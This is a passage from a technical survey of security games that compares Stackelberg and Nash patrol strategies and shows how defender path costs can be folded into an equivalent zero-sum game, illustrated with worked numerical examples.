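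In Korzhyk and colleagues' counterexample, one patrol visits either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. Each cell gives the payoff when the target is covered, followed by the payoff when it is uncovered.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Targets 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10, 9 | −2, −3 | 1, 0 |
| Attacker | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 0, 1 |

The attacker never wants targets 3 and 4, since they are worth at most 1 to the attacker and target 2 is always worth at least 3. If the patrol is hidden, the defender therefore always sends it to targets 1 and 2, the attacker hits target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the defender announces the policy, it does better by sending the patrol to targets 3 and 4 half the time. The attacker then expects 3.5 from either target 1 or target 2, the tie-breaking rule selects target 1, and the defender gets 9.5.

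If the patrol could skip target 1, the defender would cover target 2 every day and target 1 on two days out of three. Announcing that policy gives the defender a payoff of about 9.67, and the policy is also a Nash strategy.

The checkpoints at Los Angeles airport meet the condition because each covers a single target, but air marshals do not because they have to fly complete tours. In principle a marshal could fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but Korzhyk and colleagues note that the marshal would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking on that leg, and the attacker would have to believe it.

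The same patrol strategy can lead to different losses depending on whether the attacker can see it. In the two-site example with the escape road, the patrol guards each site half the time in both versions, but the defender loses 3 if the policy is public and 4 if it is hidden. A public patrol can guard the far site slightly more often, which draws the attack to the near one. If attackers cannot see the patrol, this change has no effect on which site they attack.

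Korzhyk and colleagues also consider a defender who thinks the attacker will see the defender's strategy with some probability. A strategy that is both Stackelberg and Nash remains an equilibrium strategy whatever that probability is. When the Stackelberg and Nash strategies differ, the best strategy at intermediate probabilities may be neither of them.

### Several attacks at once

The agreement between the two equilibria breaks down if the attacker can hit more than one target, even when every patrol covers a single target. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets, one patrol and two simultaneous attacks:

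| | Target 1 | Targets 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, covered and uncovered | −10, −11 | 0, −3 |
| Attacker, covered and uncovered | 1, 3 | 0, 2 |

An attack on target 1 is a disaster whether or not the patrol is there. If the defender announces the patrol policy, it covers target 1 two thirds of the time, solely to deter the attacker, who hits the other two targets instead. The defender's expected payoff is −5. If the patrol is hidden, it cannot deter the attacker, who always hits target 1 and splits the second attack between the other two. The defender then never patrols target 1, because doing so would reduce the loss by only 1, and its expected payoff is −12.5.

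With a single attack this cannot happen. If the attacker always hit target 1, the defender would have no reason to protect any other target and would send the patrol to target 1. With the second attack, the defender has a better place to send it.

To find out how often the two equilibria differ, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each setting, varying the numbers of patrols, attacks and schedules and the size of the schedules. Every game had ten targets, with payoffs drawn from the whole numbers between −10 and 10. For each game, they computed a Stackelberg strategy and then used a linear program to check whether any attack would make it part of a Nash equilibrium.

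With one attack and one target per schedule, the result always held, as the theorem guarantees. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, which broke the subset condition, it failed in fewer than 6% of games, and in none when there were enough schedules. With two or three attacks, it failed often in most settings.

The 6% figure is reassuring for air marshals, who have a very large number of schedules, mostly pairs of flights. It is weaker evidence about other real games, because random payoffs make the defender's problem easier. Krever and colleagues prove that, in a class of random security games with many targets and schedules, a single patrol can bring the defender's expected loss close to zero. In their elephant game, the defender's Stackelberg strategy mixed nine plans, compared with an average of two or fewer in randomized versions of the same game.

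### A game that is not zero-sum underneath

The general-sum model adds something because the rescaling that links every security game to a zero-sum one changes the attack probabilities. A game is strategically zero-sum only if multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive constant and removing amounts that the player cannot influence produces a zero-sum game with the same Nash equilibria.

Korzhyk and colleagues show that their game with three equally attractive targets fails this test. The attacker gets 1 from an uncovered target, the defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for a capture, depending on the target, and all other payoffs are 0. Multiplying the defender's payoffs by $u$ and the attacker's by $v$ makes the two add up to $v$ when the guard is at the wrong target, and to $u$, $2u$ or $3u$ when the guard is at the right one. To pass the test, each total must be the sum of two numbers, one depending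 only on the guard's position and the other only on the attacker's choice. Since all six "wrong target" totals equal $v$, neither number can vary, so the other three totals would also have to equal $v$. But $u$, $2u$ and $3u$ are equal only if $u$ is zero.

In the zero-sum game built from the attacker's payoffs, the guard and the attacker each choose among the three targets with equal probability. In the real game, where the two sides value the targets differently, the guard still does so, but the attacker hits the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. A modeller who used the zero-sum game would find the correct hidden patrol but mispredict the attacks.

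The theorems of Korzhyk and colleagues and of Xu all assume that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether it was covered, so the formula for the defender's gain from changing patrols includes coverage probabilities but not routes. If routes cost money, the gain also includes the difference in cost, which does not depend on the attack. Because the factor $\lambda$ generally varies with the attack probabilities, no single zero-sum game can scale that cost correctly for every attack. The program with one probability per plan still works, because it works for any payoffs, but an announced patrol is no longer guaranteed in general to be right against an attacker who isn't watching.

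## The case for charging the defender for movement

A ranger team that drives an extra 40 kilometres a day costs its park about $47 more, at Krever and colleagues' estimate of $1.17 per kilometre. In the models described so far, this cost doesn't affect any player's payoff, so the defender takes the longer drive if it reduces the expected loss at all.

In the two-site example, suppose the guard's base is at the near site, so guarding it has no cost, and a trip to the far site has a cost of 3 in the same units as the losses. The zero-sum patrol sends the guard to the far site two days out of three, so the defender's average travel cost is 2 a day. The linear program leaves out this cost, which is half the expected loss of 4.

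The comparison also makes the zero-sum model look better than it is, because the defender incurs travel costs every day but loses 4 only when there is an attack. If the attacker comes one day in ten, the defender's travel costs total 20 per attack, compared with a loss of 4 from the attack itself. Attacks may be rare because of the patrols, so this does not mean that the defender should stop patrolling. But a defender who considers only attack losses when planning patrols is minimizing the smaller part of the total cost.

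Limiting each patrol to the routes it can finish in time does not account for the cost of movement, since a faster route can cost more. A helicopter might cross a ridge in ten minutes when a truck takes an hour to drive around it, but the helicopter is more expensive to run. If only time counts, the helicopter is always the better choice.

### A running bill for every move

Vorobeychik and colleagues include movement costs in their game with an attacker who can see where the patrol is. Moving along the edge from site $i$ to site $j$ takes one time step and costs the defender $c_{ij}$. The edges have directions, so going upstream can cost a boat more than coming back. Some nodes, such as the patrol's base, may not be worth attacking, and the modeller sets the attacker's payoff there to zero.

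The defender has several identical patrols and chooses which sites they will occupy at the next step. Suppose two patrols are at A and B and must move to C and D. The attacker does not care which patrol goes where, but the defender's costs may differ:

| | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|
| From A | 5 | 1 |
| From B | 2 | 4 |

Sending the patrol at A to C and the one at B to D costs 9, while the other assignment costs 3. Vorobeychik and colleagues charge the defender for the cheapest assignment that uses only existing edges and sends one patrol to each new site. Mathematicians call such an assignment a perfect matching. If $z$ is the current set of occupied sites and $z'$ the next one, the cost of the move is

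$$c_{zz'}=\min_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}c_{ij},$$

where $M$ ranges over the perfect matchings from $z$ to $z'$. If there is no perfect matching, the defender cannot make the move.

The defender announces a policy that gives the probability of each possible next move. These probabilities can depend on the patrols' recent moves as well as their current positions, which can help the defender a great deal even when movement is free. In one of Vorobeychik and colleagues' examples, a patrol can move between two sites worth 1 each or go to a worthless third site that it can never leave. Each step of delay multiplies a payoff by 0.9 for the attacker and 0.1 for the defender. If the patrol chooses between the valuable sites at random for two rounds and then goes to the worthless one, the attacker waits until the patrol is stuck there, because waiting is worth 0.81 to the attacker and striking at once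 only 0.5. The defender's discounted loss is then 0.01, compared with at least 0.08 under any policy that depends only on the patrol's current position.

At each step, the attacker knows the policy, sees the patrols' moves so far, and either waits or attacks a site. An attack takes a fixed number of steps, $h$, and fails if a patrol reaches the site in that time. The attacker strikes when the best attack available now is worth at least as much as the discounted value of waiting another step.

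The attacker's impatience affects whether movement is worth paying for. Vorobeychik and colleagues give an example based on New York Harbor in which movement is free and an attack takes one step. If the attacker is willing to wait forever, it eventually gets the full value of 1 whatever the patrol does, so staying at base is as good as any other policy, and would be the best one if movement cost anything. But if the attacker's payoff halves with every step of delay, a patrol that protects each of the two most valuable sites half the time reduces that payoff from 1 to 1/2, which gives the defender a reason to pay for fuel.

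The travel costs add up over time. Let $s$ be the recent history of moves, $\pi_{sz}$ the probability that the patrols go to the set of sites $z$ next, $c_{sz}$ the cost of that move, and $s_z$ the history after it. While the attacker waits, the defender's expected cost from history $s$ onwards is

$$P(s)=\sum_z \pi_{sz}\bigl(c_{sz}+\gamma_D\,P(s_z)\bigr),$$

where $\gamma_D$ is the defender's discount factor, the weight on a cost that comes one step later. Once the attacker strikes, the defender goes on paying for at most $h$ more steps, and stops paying as soon as a patrol reaches the attacked site. If $V_D$ is the defender's expected payoff from the attack, the defender's problem is to maximize

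$$V_D(z_0)-P(z_0),$$

where $z_0$ is the patrols' starting position. The attacker's payoff contains no such cost term.

The attacker can change the defender's total movement cost by choosing when to strike. Suppose every move costs 1 and the defender's discount factor is $\gamma_D=0.9$. If no attack ever comes, the defender's total discounted cost is $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. If the attacker strikes at the start and the attack takes one step, the total is 1. In a game with one patrol and one attack, by contrast, the attacker cannot affect the defender's travel costs.

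Charging the defender for movement can make it better to allow an attack. If patrolling indefinitely would prevent all attacks at a cost of 10, and an attack would do less than 10 worth of damage, the defender does better to stay at base. This is partly sensible, because some sites are not worth the fuel. But the game ends with the attack, whereas a real coast guard would keep patrolling afterwards and keep incurring the cost. The model therefore understates the cost of letting an attack happen.

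Vorobeychik and colleagues call a game of this kind zero-sum only if every edge cost is zero, the players have the same discount factor, and their payoffs from the attack are exactly opposed. By this definition, a game with any positive edge cost is not zero-sum, even if it has the same equilibria as some zero-sum game.

Outside the zero-sum case, a solver has to track both players' payoffs and the travel cost, and it also needs yes-or-no variables for whether the attacker waits and which site the attacker hits. Vorobeychik and colleagues ran their experiments on zero-sum games, so they did not measure the effect of the edge costs.

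### A price per step

GUARD, Krever and colleagues' software for building security games from public data, handles movement costs more simply. In a general-sum game, the user can set a fixed cost per step for patrols. The cost is the same on all terrain, so a road and a swamp differ only in whether a patrol can cross them.

To calculate a patrol's cost, the program first finds its route. For each set of targets, it tries every visiting order (120 for five targets), connects the targets by shortest paths from the patrol's base and back, and keeps the quickest tour. If that tour fits into the time allowed, the set becomes one of the patrol's possible schedules, and its cost is the cost per step times the number of steps travelled.

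Suppose a road leads from the base past three targets, which are one, two and three steps away. A patrol that visits them in order and drives home travels 6 steps, or 8 if it goes to the middle one first, then the nearest, then the farthest. If the patrol has to spend two time steps at a target to protect it, it waits one extra step at each, and the best tour takes 9 steps. The program allows this tour only if the game lasts at least 9 steps, but the path cost includes only the 6 steps of travel. Since the total waiting time is the same in any order, the quickest tour also has the lowest path cost.

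Because waiting is free, it is attractive to protect more targets on the way. A patrol that drives to the farthest target and protects only that one takes 7 steps and is charged for 6 of them. Protecting the other two targets as well adds two steps of waiting but no extra charge.

Krever and colleagues base their prices on real patrol costs, in dollars per kilometre for rangers in Lobéké National Park and dollars per block for police in Manhattan's Chinatown.

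| | Rangers, per km | Police, per block |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Equipment and supplies | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Fuel | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Sum of the parts | 1.11 | 0.87 |
| Price used in the game | 1.17 | 1.00 |

The parts do not add up to the price in either column. Krever and colleagues describe the ranger figure as rough and do not explain the missing six cents. They round the police figure up to a dollar because some patrols have more than two officers. These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The ranger wages are based on an assumed team of five who each earn $345 a month and travel at 15 kilometres an hour. The police wages are based on an assumed two officers who each earn $33 an hour and take a hundredth of an hour to cover a block.

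The bigger problem is that wages make up more than half of both sums, and charging them for movement but not for waiting is hard to justify. At 15 kilometres an hour, $0.65 per kilometre is $9.75 an hour for the team. The park pays the same amount when the rangers are standing next to a herd, so if wages count as a cost of patrolling, waiting should cost money too. If the park instead pays a fixed monthly salary, a longer route adds nothing to the wage bill, and the price should include only the $0.46 per kilometre for equipment and fuel. The time limit on patrols already accounts for rangers on one route being unable to patrol another.

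Krever and colleagues do not make clear whose payoff the cost belongs to. They print the cost term in the attacker's payoff but describe it as the defender's path cost and as a penalty on the defender's steps. Because the attacker cannot influence the term, moving it to the defender's payoff would not change which target the attacker prefers, but it would affect whether the two payoffs sum to zero.

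*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) shows that the elephant game charges only the defender for movement. It writes out the payoffs that GUARD's original code produces. The code multiplies $1.17 by the average width of a grid cell and by the number of steps, adds up the costs of the two patrols, and subtracts the total from the defender's payoff. In the version where a patrol covers a single target, movement costs nothing because Krever and colleagues set the price per step to zero.

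Sinha's account also shows a mismatch of units. The code divides all target values by about 16,503, the park's loss in dollars at the most valuable target, so that the largest possible loss becomes 1. It then subtracts the travel cost without rescaling it. One dollar of travel therefore counts for as much as $16,503 of lost wildlife, and on the longest patrols the travel cost outweighs everything at stake at the targets. The argument for including a travel cost does not depend on this programming error. But a model that includes one has to measure it on the same scale as the losses, which a zero-sum model never requires.

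### The same payoff outside patrolling

In other security models, both the attack and the defender's own plan reduce the defender's payoff. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (Varshney and Wu, 2026) applies this idea to 6G, the planned next generation of mobile networks. The defender designs the network and decides which parts of its software to split into separate modules. Splitting creates points where the defender can monitor traffic, but each new connection between modules is also a possible way in for an attacker.

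Every additional module has a running cost, and every connection between modules has to be tested, certified and kept in sync. The defender also spends money on monitoring and on making connections harder to break into. The total that the defender wants to minimize is

*cost of the design + cost of protection + λ × loss from the attack,*

where λ converts the loss into the same units as the other costs. The attacker sees the design, then chooses a route through the network and how much effort to put into it, and pays only for that effort.

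This gives a simple test for whether an extra connection is worthwhile. Let $\Theta$ be the expected damage per unit of effort on the attacker's best route. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the attacker's effort is proportional to $\Theta$, so the loss is proportional to $\Theta^2$. Changing from one design to another is worthwhile exactly when

$$\text{increase in the defender's own costs} \;<\; \beta\left(\Theta_{\text{old}}^2-\Theta_{\text{new}}^2\right),$$

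where $\beta$ is λ divided by a constant that measures how expensive effort is for the attacker. Longer patrol routes should pass the same kind of test: they are worth taking if they reduce the expected loss by more than they add to the cost of travel, after the attacker has adjusted to the new patrol.

Varshney and Wu try this on a stylized network with 15 functions and eight places where it could be split. They compare all 256 combinations of splits, choosing the best protection for each. They multiply the loss by 0.4 in the total.

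| | Loss from the attack | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|
| No splits | 2.10 | 1.06 |
| Best design, six modules | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| All splits, 15 modules | 0.97 | 1.14 |

A defender who considered only the loss from the attack would prefer the fully split network to the unsplit one, since the loss is less than half as large. Once the defender's own costs are included, the fully split network is the worst of the three. Varshney and Wu chose their numbers to produce plausible cases and did not estimate them from real incidents. Their example shows that counting the defender's costs can reverse a decision, but not how often it would.

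The defender can also be the traveller. In Banik and Bopardikar's *Secure Route Planning Using Dynamic Games with Stopping States* (2020), a vehicle such as a delivery drone crosses a road map while an attacker picks one road to attack. At each stage of a road, the vehicle decides whether to switch on a countermeasure that uses energy, and the attacker decides whether to attack. In one example, a stage costs the vehicle 30 with the countermeasure on, 70 if an attack comes while it is off, and 10, the cost of moving, if it is off and there is no attack.

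In Banik and Bopardikar's model, the vehicle has to weigh a short route that the attacker expects against a longer, safer one. Raising the cost of moving makes the vehicle more likely to take the shortest route, while raising the damage from an attack makes it less likely.

Banik and Bopardikar include the vehicle's movement costs but keep the game zero-sum by counting the vehicle's entire cost as the attacker's gain. If the vehicle travels along a road with six stages while the attacker waits on another road, the vehicle incurs a cost of 60 and the attacker gains 60 for an attack that never took place. This makes sense if the attacker wants to drain the vehicle's battery, but less sense if the attacker is a thief who wants the parcel. Banik and Bopardikar suggest games with separate objectives for the two sides as future work.

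## When a game with path costs is still zero-sum underneath

Banik and Bopardikar count the vehicle's movement costs as the attacker's gain, but this doesn't change where a thief attacks. The vehicle incurs those costs wherever the thief waits, so a thief who ignores them would attack the same road as a saboteur who gains from them. By the same argument, many games with path costs have the same Nash equilibria as a zero-sum game, and one linear program can solve them.

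### Moving a cost to the other side

Suppose the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses in the attack, $L(r,t)$. The defender also pays the path cost $k(r)$, and the attacker pays an attack cost, written $q(t)$. The payoffs are

$$\text{attacker: } L(r,t)-q(t),\qquad \text{defender: } -L(r,t)-k(r).$$

They add up to $-q(t)-k(r)$. Now give the attacker an extra $k(r)$ and the defender an extra $q(t)$:

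$$\text{attacker: } L(r,t)+k(r)-q(t),\qquad \text{defender: } -L(r,t)-k(r)+q(t).$$

These cancel exactly. Against a patrol that uses plan $r$ with probability $x_r$, the attacker now expects from target $t$

$$\sum_r x_r L(r,t)\;-\;q(t)\;+\;\sum_r x_r k(r).$$

The last sum is the same for every target, so it doesn't change which targets are best for the attacker. The extra term in the defender's payoff depends only on where the attacker strikes, so it doesn't change which plan is best for the defender. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of best responses, so the original game and the augmented zero-sum game have the same Nash equilibria.

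In the two-site example, suppose the guard's base is away from both sites. A trip costs 1 to the near site and 4 to the far one, and the guard can stay at home for nothing. The attacker's payoffs in the augmented game are:

| | Attack near | Attack far |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 6 | 12 |
| Go near | 0 + 1 = 1 | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| Go far | 6 + 4 = 10 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

The attacker only ever compares cells in the same row, and the trip cost adds the same amount to both.

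In this table's equilibrium, the guard goes near a third of the time and far two thirds, and the attacker hits each site half the time. These strategies are also an equilibrium of the original game. There, the attacker gets nothing from the guard's trips and expects 4 from either site. The defender's expected cost is $1+6=7$ for going near, $4+3=7$ for going far and 9 for staying home. The value of the augmented game is 7, the defender's total cost, which is the attacker's real gain of 4 plus the average trip cost of 3.

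The linear program for the minimax strategy only needs $L(r,t)+k(r)$ in place of $L(r,t)$ in each constraint. Its solution still gives the defender a guarantee against any attacker, and because the defender bears the path costs, the guarantee now covers losses and path costs together.

Attack costs weaken that guarantee. If attacking the far site costs the attacker 2, the entries in the far column fall to 10, 11 and 2, and the guard goes to the near site four ninths of the time. If the attacker turns out not to mind that cost, attacking the far site raises the defender's total cost to 8. A patrol that ignored attack costs would have kept it to 7.

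Path costs also change which player's expected payoff is the same in every Nash equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues found that, without path costs, the attacker's is the same while the defender's can vary. When the attack payoffs sum to zero and the defender's path cost is the only addition, the defender's is the same while the attacker's can vary. Suppose there is a single site worth 6, and the path cost of a trip there is also 6. Going and staying home are equally good for the defender, so any mixture of the two is an equilibrium strategy. The defender always loses 6, while the attacker may get anything from 0 to 6.

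The analysis above applies to hidden patrols. A defender who announces a policy can influence where the attack falls, so $q(t)$ then depends on that policy.

### The general condition

Moulin and Vial defined strategically zero-sum games in 1978, and theirs is the test that Korzhyk and colleagues' three-target game failed. The weighted total of the two payoffs must split into a part $f$ that depends only on the defender's plan and a part $g$ that depends only on the attacker's. In symbols, there must be constants $u>0$ and $v>0$ such that, for every $r$ and $t$,

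$$u\,U_d(r,t)+v\,U_a(r,t)=f(r)+g(t).$$

The game with path costs meets the condition with $u=v=1$, $f(r)=-k(r)$ and $g(t)=-q(t)$.

Heyman and Gupta (2019) recount in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games* that Moulin and Vial were studying a different question, which was when players who mix over all their plans could not do better by coordinating their choices. Heyman and Gupta also prove that rescaling a player's payoffs, or adding terms the player doesn't control, leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. Other researchers had used this fact, usually without proof, and Heyman and Gupta found no proof in the literature.

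The condition is easy to check by hand. Call the weighted total $M(r,t)$ and take any two plans and any two targets. If $M(r,t)=f(r)+g(t)$, then

$$M(r,t)-M(r,t')-M(r',t)+M(r',t')=0,$$

because every $f$ and every $g$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. A path cost cancels in the same way. So a path cost that depends only on the route can neither take a game out of the strategically zero-sum class nor bring one into it, however large it is. Only the payoffs from the attack matter.

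With the standard four payoffs per target, a game is strategically zero-sum if the ratio of the attacker's loss from coverage to the defender's gain is the same at every target. In Jain and colleagues' example, covering the target raises the defender's payoff by 25 and lowers the attacker's payoff by 40, a ratio of 1.6. If every target had this ratio, the game would be strategically zero-sum, even though the payoffs do not sum to zero. Publicity that the attacker gets whether or not the attack succeeds does not change this, since it goes into $g(t)$.

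The ratio also determines how to convert costs. If the park valued every target ten times as highly as a poacher did, the augmented game, measured in the park's money, would count a dollar of the poacher's expenses as ten dollars and a dollar of the rangers' fuel as one.

A game with path costs is not strictly competitive, because a change in one player's payoff doesn't always move the other's in the opposite direction. If the guard drives to the far site while the attacker hits the near one, the defender's payoff is 4 lower than if the guard had stayed home, but the attacker's is no higher. Even so, both players choose as if their interests were exactly opposed.

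A game can fail Moulin and Vial's test and still have the same Nash equilibria as a zero-sum game. One example is a game where each side has a single plan that is best whatever the other does. Moulin and Vial's definition of equivalence is stricter. It requires each player to rank all their mixed strategies in the same order in both games, whatever the opponent does. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) reports their proof that two games meet this definition only when each player's payoffs in one game are a positive multiple of their payoffs in the other, plus a term the player doesn't control.

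A modeller who knows the path costs can add them to the table, but someone who has only the two finished payoff tables needs an algorithm. Heyman and Gupta's algorithm checks whether the tables have an equivalent zero-sum game and, if so, returns one, in time proportional to the number of cells. Applying Moulin and Vial's characterization takes time proportional to the cube of that number, according to an analysis by Kontogiannis and Spirakis. For a game with 9,075 routes and ten targets, about the size of the seven-step elephant game, the first method takes roughly 90,000 steps and the second roughly 750 trillion.

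### Where modellers have used it

*Non-additive Security Games* (Wang, Liu and Shroff, 2017) studies targets that depend on one another, such as parts of a power grid. The loss from a group of successful attacks need not be the sum of the separate losses. The attacker chooses any set of targets to attack and the defender any set to protect, and each pays a cost for the chosen set. The paper proves that the Nash equilibria are those of the zero-sum game with payoff *loss − attacker's cost + defender's cost*, which is the augmented game again.

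They use costs instead of a limit on the number of patrols, and the cost of covering several targets need not equal the sum of their separate costs either. This suits patrol routes, because a trip to two neighbouring sites may cost little more than a trip to one.

The difficulty is the game's size, since 20 targets give each side more than a million possible sets of targets. Wang and colleagues shrink the game by keeping only the groups of targets that interact. If two substations are worth 5 each but 30 together, the pair has an interaction value of 20. If a trip to either of two sites costs 10 and a trip to both costs 11, the interaction is −9. When few groups interact, the game needs far fewer variables, although finding the defender's best plan can still be hard.

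*Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2015) uses the same technique in computer security. It models a manager at a small firm who decides how strictly to apply a safeguard, such as scanning for software flaws. Stricter levels slow the computers down, annoy the staff and require retraining. The paper subtracts these indirect costs from the firm's payoff and adds them to the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum.

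Fielder and colleagues anticipate the objection that a hacker doesn't care about the firm's staff morale. Their answer assumes that the indirect cost is a linear function of the loss from an attack, which is hard to believe and isn't needed. The indirect cost depends only on the level the manager chooses, so it can be any size without affecting the hacker's choice. In their own comparison of two targets, the cost appears on both sides and cancels.

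In Szeszlér (2018), *Hitting a Path*, the defender chooses a path through a network and the attacker chooses a link to hit. The attacker pays the cost of the attack to the defender, and collects the damage only if the link is on the path. Szeszlér concedes that this "might seem unrealistic", since a real defender doesn't receive the money. He points out that if the attacker pays the cost but the defender doesn't receive it, the sum of the payoffs depends only on the attacker's choice, so the Nash equilibria are the same.

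Suppose the defender can send traffic over either of two parallel links, with damage values of 6 and 12, and attacking the more valuable link costs the attacker 2. Szeszlér's formula gives a game value of $10/3$, which is the attacker's expected gain. The defender's actual expected loss is 4, because the defender doesn't receive the attack cost of 2 that the attacker incurs a third of the time.

*Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* (Dahan, Amin and Jaillet, 2018) gives both players costs. One player sends goods through a network and pays to transport them. The other can stop traffic on any number of links and pays for each one. The sender may be a smuggler facing a security agency, or a pipeline operator facing saboteurs. If the sender pays transport costs even on goods that never arrive, each player's costs depend only on that player's own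 choice. The goods that arrive and the goods that are lost add up to the amount sent, which the sender alone decides. The game is therefore strategically zero-sum.

Dahan and colleagues find all the game's Nash equilibria by solving a minimum-cost circulation problem, a standard calculation of the lowest-cost way to send flow around a network. The solution gives the sender's flows and the probability that the agency guards each link. They need a second algorithm to work out which links to guard on the same day, because the probabilities alone don't determine this. If a road has two links and the agency guards each 30% of the time, it stops 30% of the traffic by always guarding them together and 60% by guarding them on different days.

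Transport costs also change which links matter. If goods are worth 1 per unit, a smuggler who pays 0.1 to use a short road breaks even when the agency stops 90% of its traffic. On a long road that costs 0.4, the smuggler breaks even at 60%. The agency therefore has to stop traffic at different rates on different roads, and may have to guard several links along the same road. In models without transport costs, the critical links usually form a single set that cuts the network in two.

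GUARD, by Krever and colleagues, is another example. Its printed formula adds the defender's path cost to the attacker's payoff, and its code subtracts the cost from the defender's payoff. If the two sides value the targets equally, the formula and the code together give the augmented game. If the cost appeared only in the attacker's payoff, it would not affect the equilibrium, because it would never reduce the defender's payoff.

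Krever and colleagues offer the path cost only in general-sum games. This restriction is unnecessary when patrols are hidden and the attack payoffs sum to zero, because a user could subtract the cost from the defender's payoff, add it to the attacker's, and use the software's fast zero-sum solvers.

### Where it breaks down

The argument fails if the two sides value targets in different proportions. Take the two-site example with the escape road, where both sites are worth 12 to the attacker but the defender loses 6 at the near site and 12 at the far one. Suppose a trip to either site costs 5, and the patrol is hidden. A modeller could build a zero-sum game from either side's values and add the trip costs, but both versions give the wrong patrol:

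| Game | The guard's patrol |
|---|---|
| Real game | Always stays home |
| Zero-sum, attacker's values | Goes out every day, half the time to each site |
| Zero-sum, defender's losses | Goes far on half the days, otherwise stays home |

In the real game, an attacker who is indifferent between the sites can attack the near site two thirds of the time. A trip to either site then prevents an expected loss of 4 and costs 5, so the guard stays home. Without path costs, the attacker's values would give the right hidden patrol, as Korzhyk and colleagues proved, because the guard would only have to choose between sites. With path costs, the guard also has to decide whether to make a trip at all, which depends on the defender's actual losses.

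Some of these games can be solved in polynomial time because they become "rank-1" after rescaling the payoffs and removing the terms in each player's payoff that the player doesn't control. In a rank-1 game, the two payoffs add up to one number for the defender's plan multiplied by one number for the attacker's. *A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games* (Heyman, 2019) shows how to recognize games that can be converted this way. The escape-road game qualifies because only the near site is out of proportion. In the elephant game, the ratio changes with every target's distance from the river, so the method is unlikely to help.

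The argument also fails when a cost depends on both players' choices. In Vorobeychik and colleagues' game, payments stop when the attack ends, so constant patrolling can cost 10 if the attacker never strikes but only 1 if the attacker strikes at once. Staying at base costs nothing either way. The four-cell test on these costs gives $1-10-0+0=-9$ instead of the required zero. If patrol costs continued after the attack, they would depend only on the defender's policy and would cancel.

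Unequal discounting has the same effect as unequal target values. In Vorobeychik and colleagues' example of a patrol that gets stuck, the discount factor is 0.9 for the attacker and 0.1 for the defender. The ratio of the attacker's stakes to the defender's therefore grows ninefold with each step of delay, and no single pair of constants can correct for it.

Their game is much harder to solve when it is not zero-sum. Their program for the zero-sum version handled 1,000 targets in under 200 seconds, while their approximate method for the general version was reaching its limit at 50.

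The payoff tables also assume that a plan used on a third of days costs a third as much as one used every day. This is true of fuel but not of a boat hired for the season. Suppose the near site is free to reach, but the far site needs a boat that costs 3 a day all season if the guard ever uses it. To keep the guard mixing between the sites, the attacker must hit the near one two thirds of the time. The defender then expects to lose 4 to attacks and pay 3 for the boat. Keeping the guard at the near site would also lose 4 but save the 3, so the defender cancels the boat. The attacker then always hits the far site, which makes the boat worth hiring again. This game therefore has no Nash equilibrium.

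Moving the boat's cost into the attacker's payoff would still leave the attacker's choice unchanged, but the minimax theorem doesn't cover a fixed fee of this kind. It does extend to costs that rise faster than use, such as overtime pay. With such costs, an equilibrium exists, and the defender can find it by solving a convex program, a generalization of a linear program that standard software also handles.

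## How path costs move the patrol and the attack

A game with path costs has the same Nash equilibria as its augmented zero-sum game, so a few lines of arithmetic are enough to follow the two-site example as travel gets more expensive. Let a trip to the far site always cost four times as much as a trip to the near one, and let the price of fuel rise. The guard can stay at home for nothing, and the patrol is hidden. The equilibria at four fuel prices are:

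| Trip cost (near, far) | Guard (near, far, home) | Attack (near, far) | Loss from the attack | Average trip cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 4 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2.5, 10 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 5/6 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 3.5, 14 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

To check the attacker's side, multiply each site's value by the chance that it is unguarded. In the first two rows both sites come to 4, and in the third both come to 6, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one. In the last row the far site yields 12 and the near one 6, so the attacker always goes far. The guard's side takes one more table, which gives the expected total cost of each plan against the attack in that row:

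| Trip cost (near, far) | Go near | Go far | Stay home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1, 4 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 2.5, 10 | 12.5 | 11 | 11 |
| 3.5, 14 | 15.5 | 14 | 12 |

In every row the guard uses only the cheapest plans, so no row leaves either player with a reason to switch.

### Why the attack moves first

In the second row, the defender pays for fuel, but the patrol is the same as in the first row. The attacker, who pays for none of the fuel, attacks the far site half the time instead of a third of the time.

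If the attacker still hit the far site a third of the time, a trip to either site would prevent an expected loss of 4. The near trip would cost 1 and the far trip 4, so the guard would always go near, and the attacker would then do better by always hitting the far site. The guard is willing to make either trip only if the far one prevents 3 more in expected loss than the near one, enough to cover the extra fuel. That happens when the attacker hits each site half the time, because a far trip then prevents an expected loss of 6 and a near trip 3.

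Fuel cost does not change the attacker's best response to a fixed patrol. The attacker still compares $6(1-p_{\text{near}})$ with $12(1-p_{\text{far}})$, where each $p$ is the chance that the guard is at that site. Against the patrol that covers the near site one-third of the time and the far site two-thirds, the attacker expects 4 from either site, so any split of attacks between them does equally well. Only an even split, though, gives the guard no reason to change plans.

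For this reason, we can predict the patrol more confidently than the attack. On average, a guard who follows the second row's patrol loses 4 to attacks and spends 3 on trips, however the attacker divides the attacks.

### When the patrol changes

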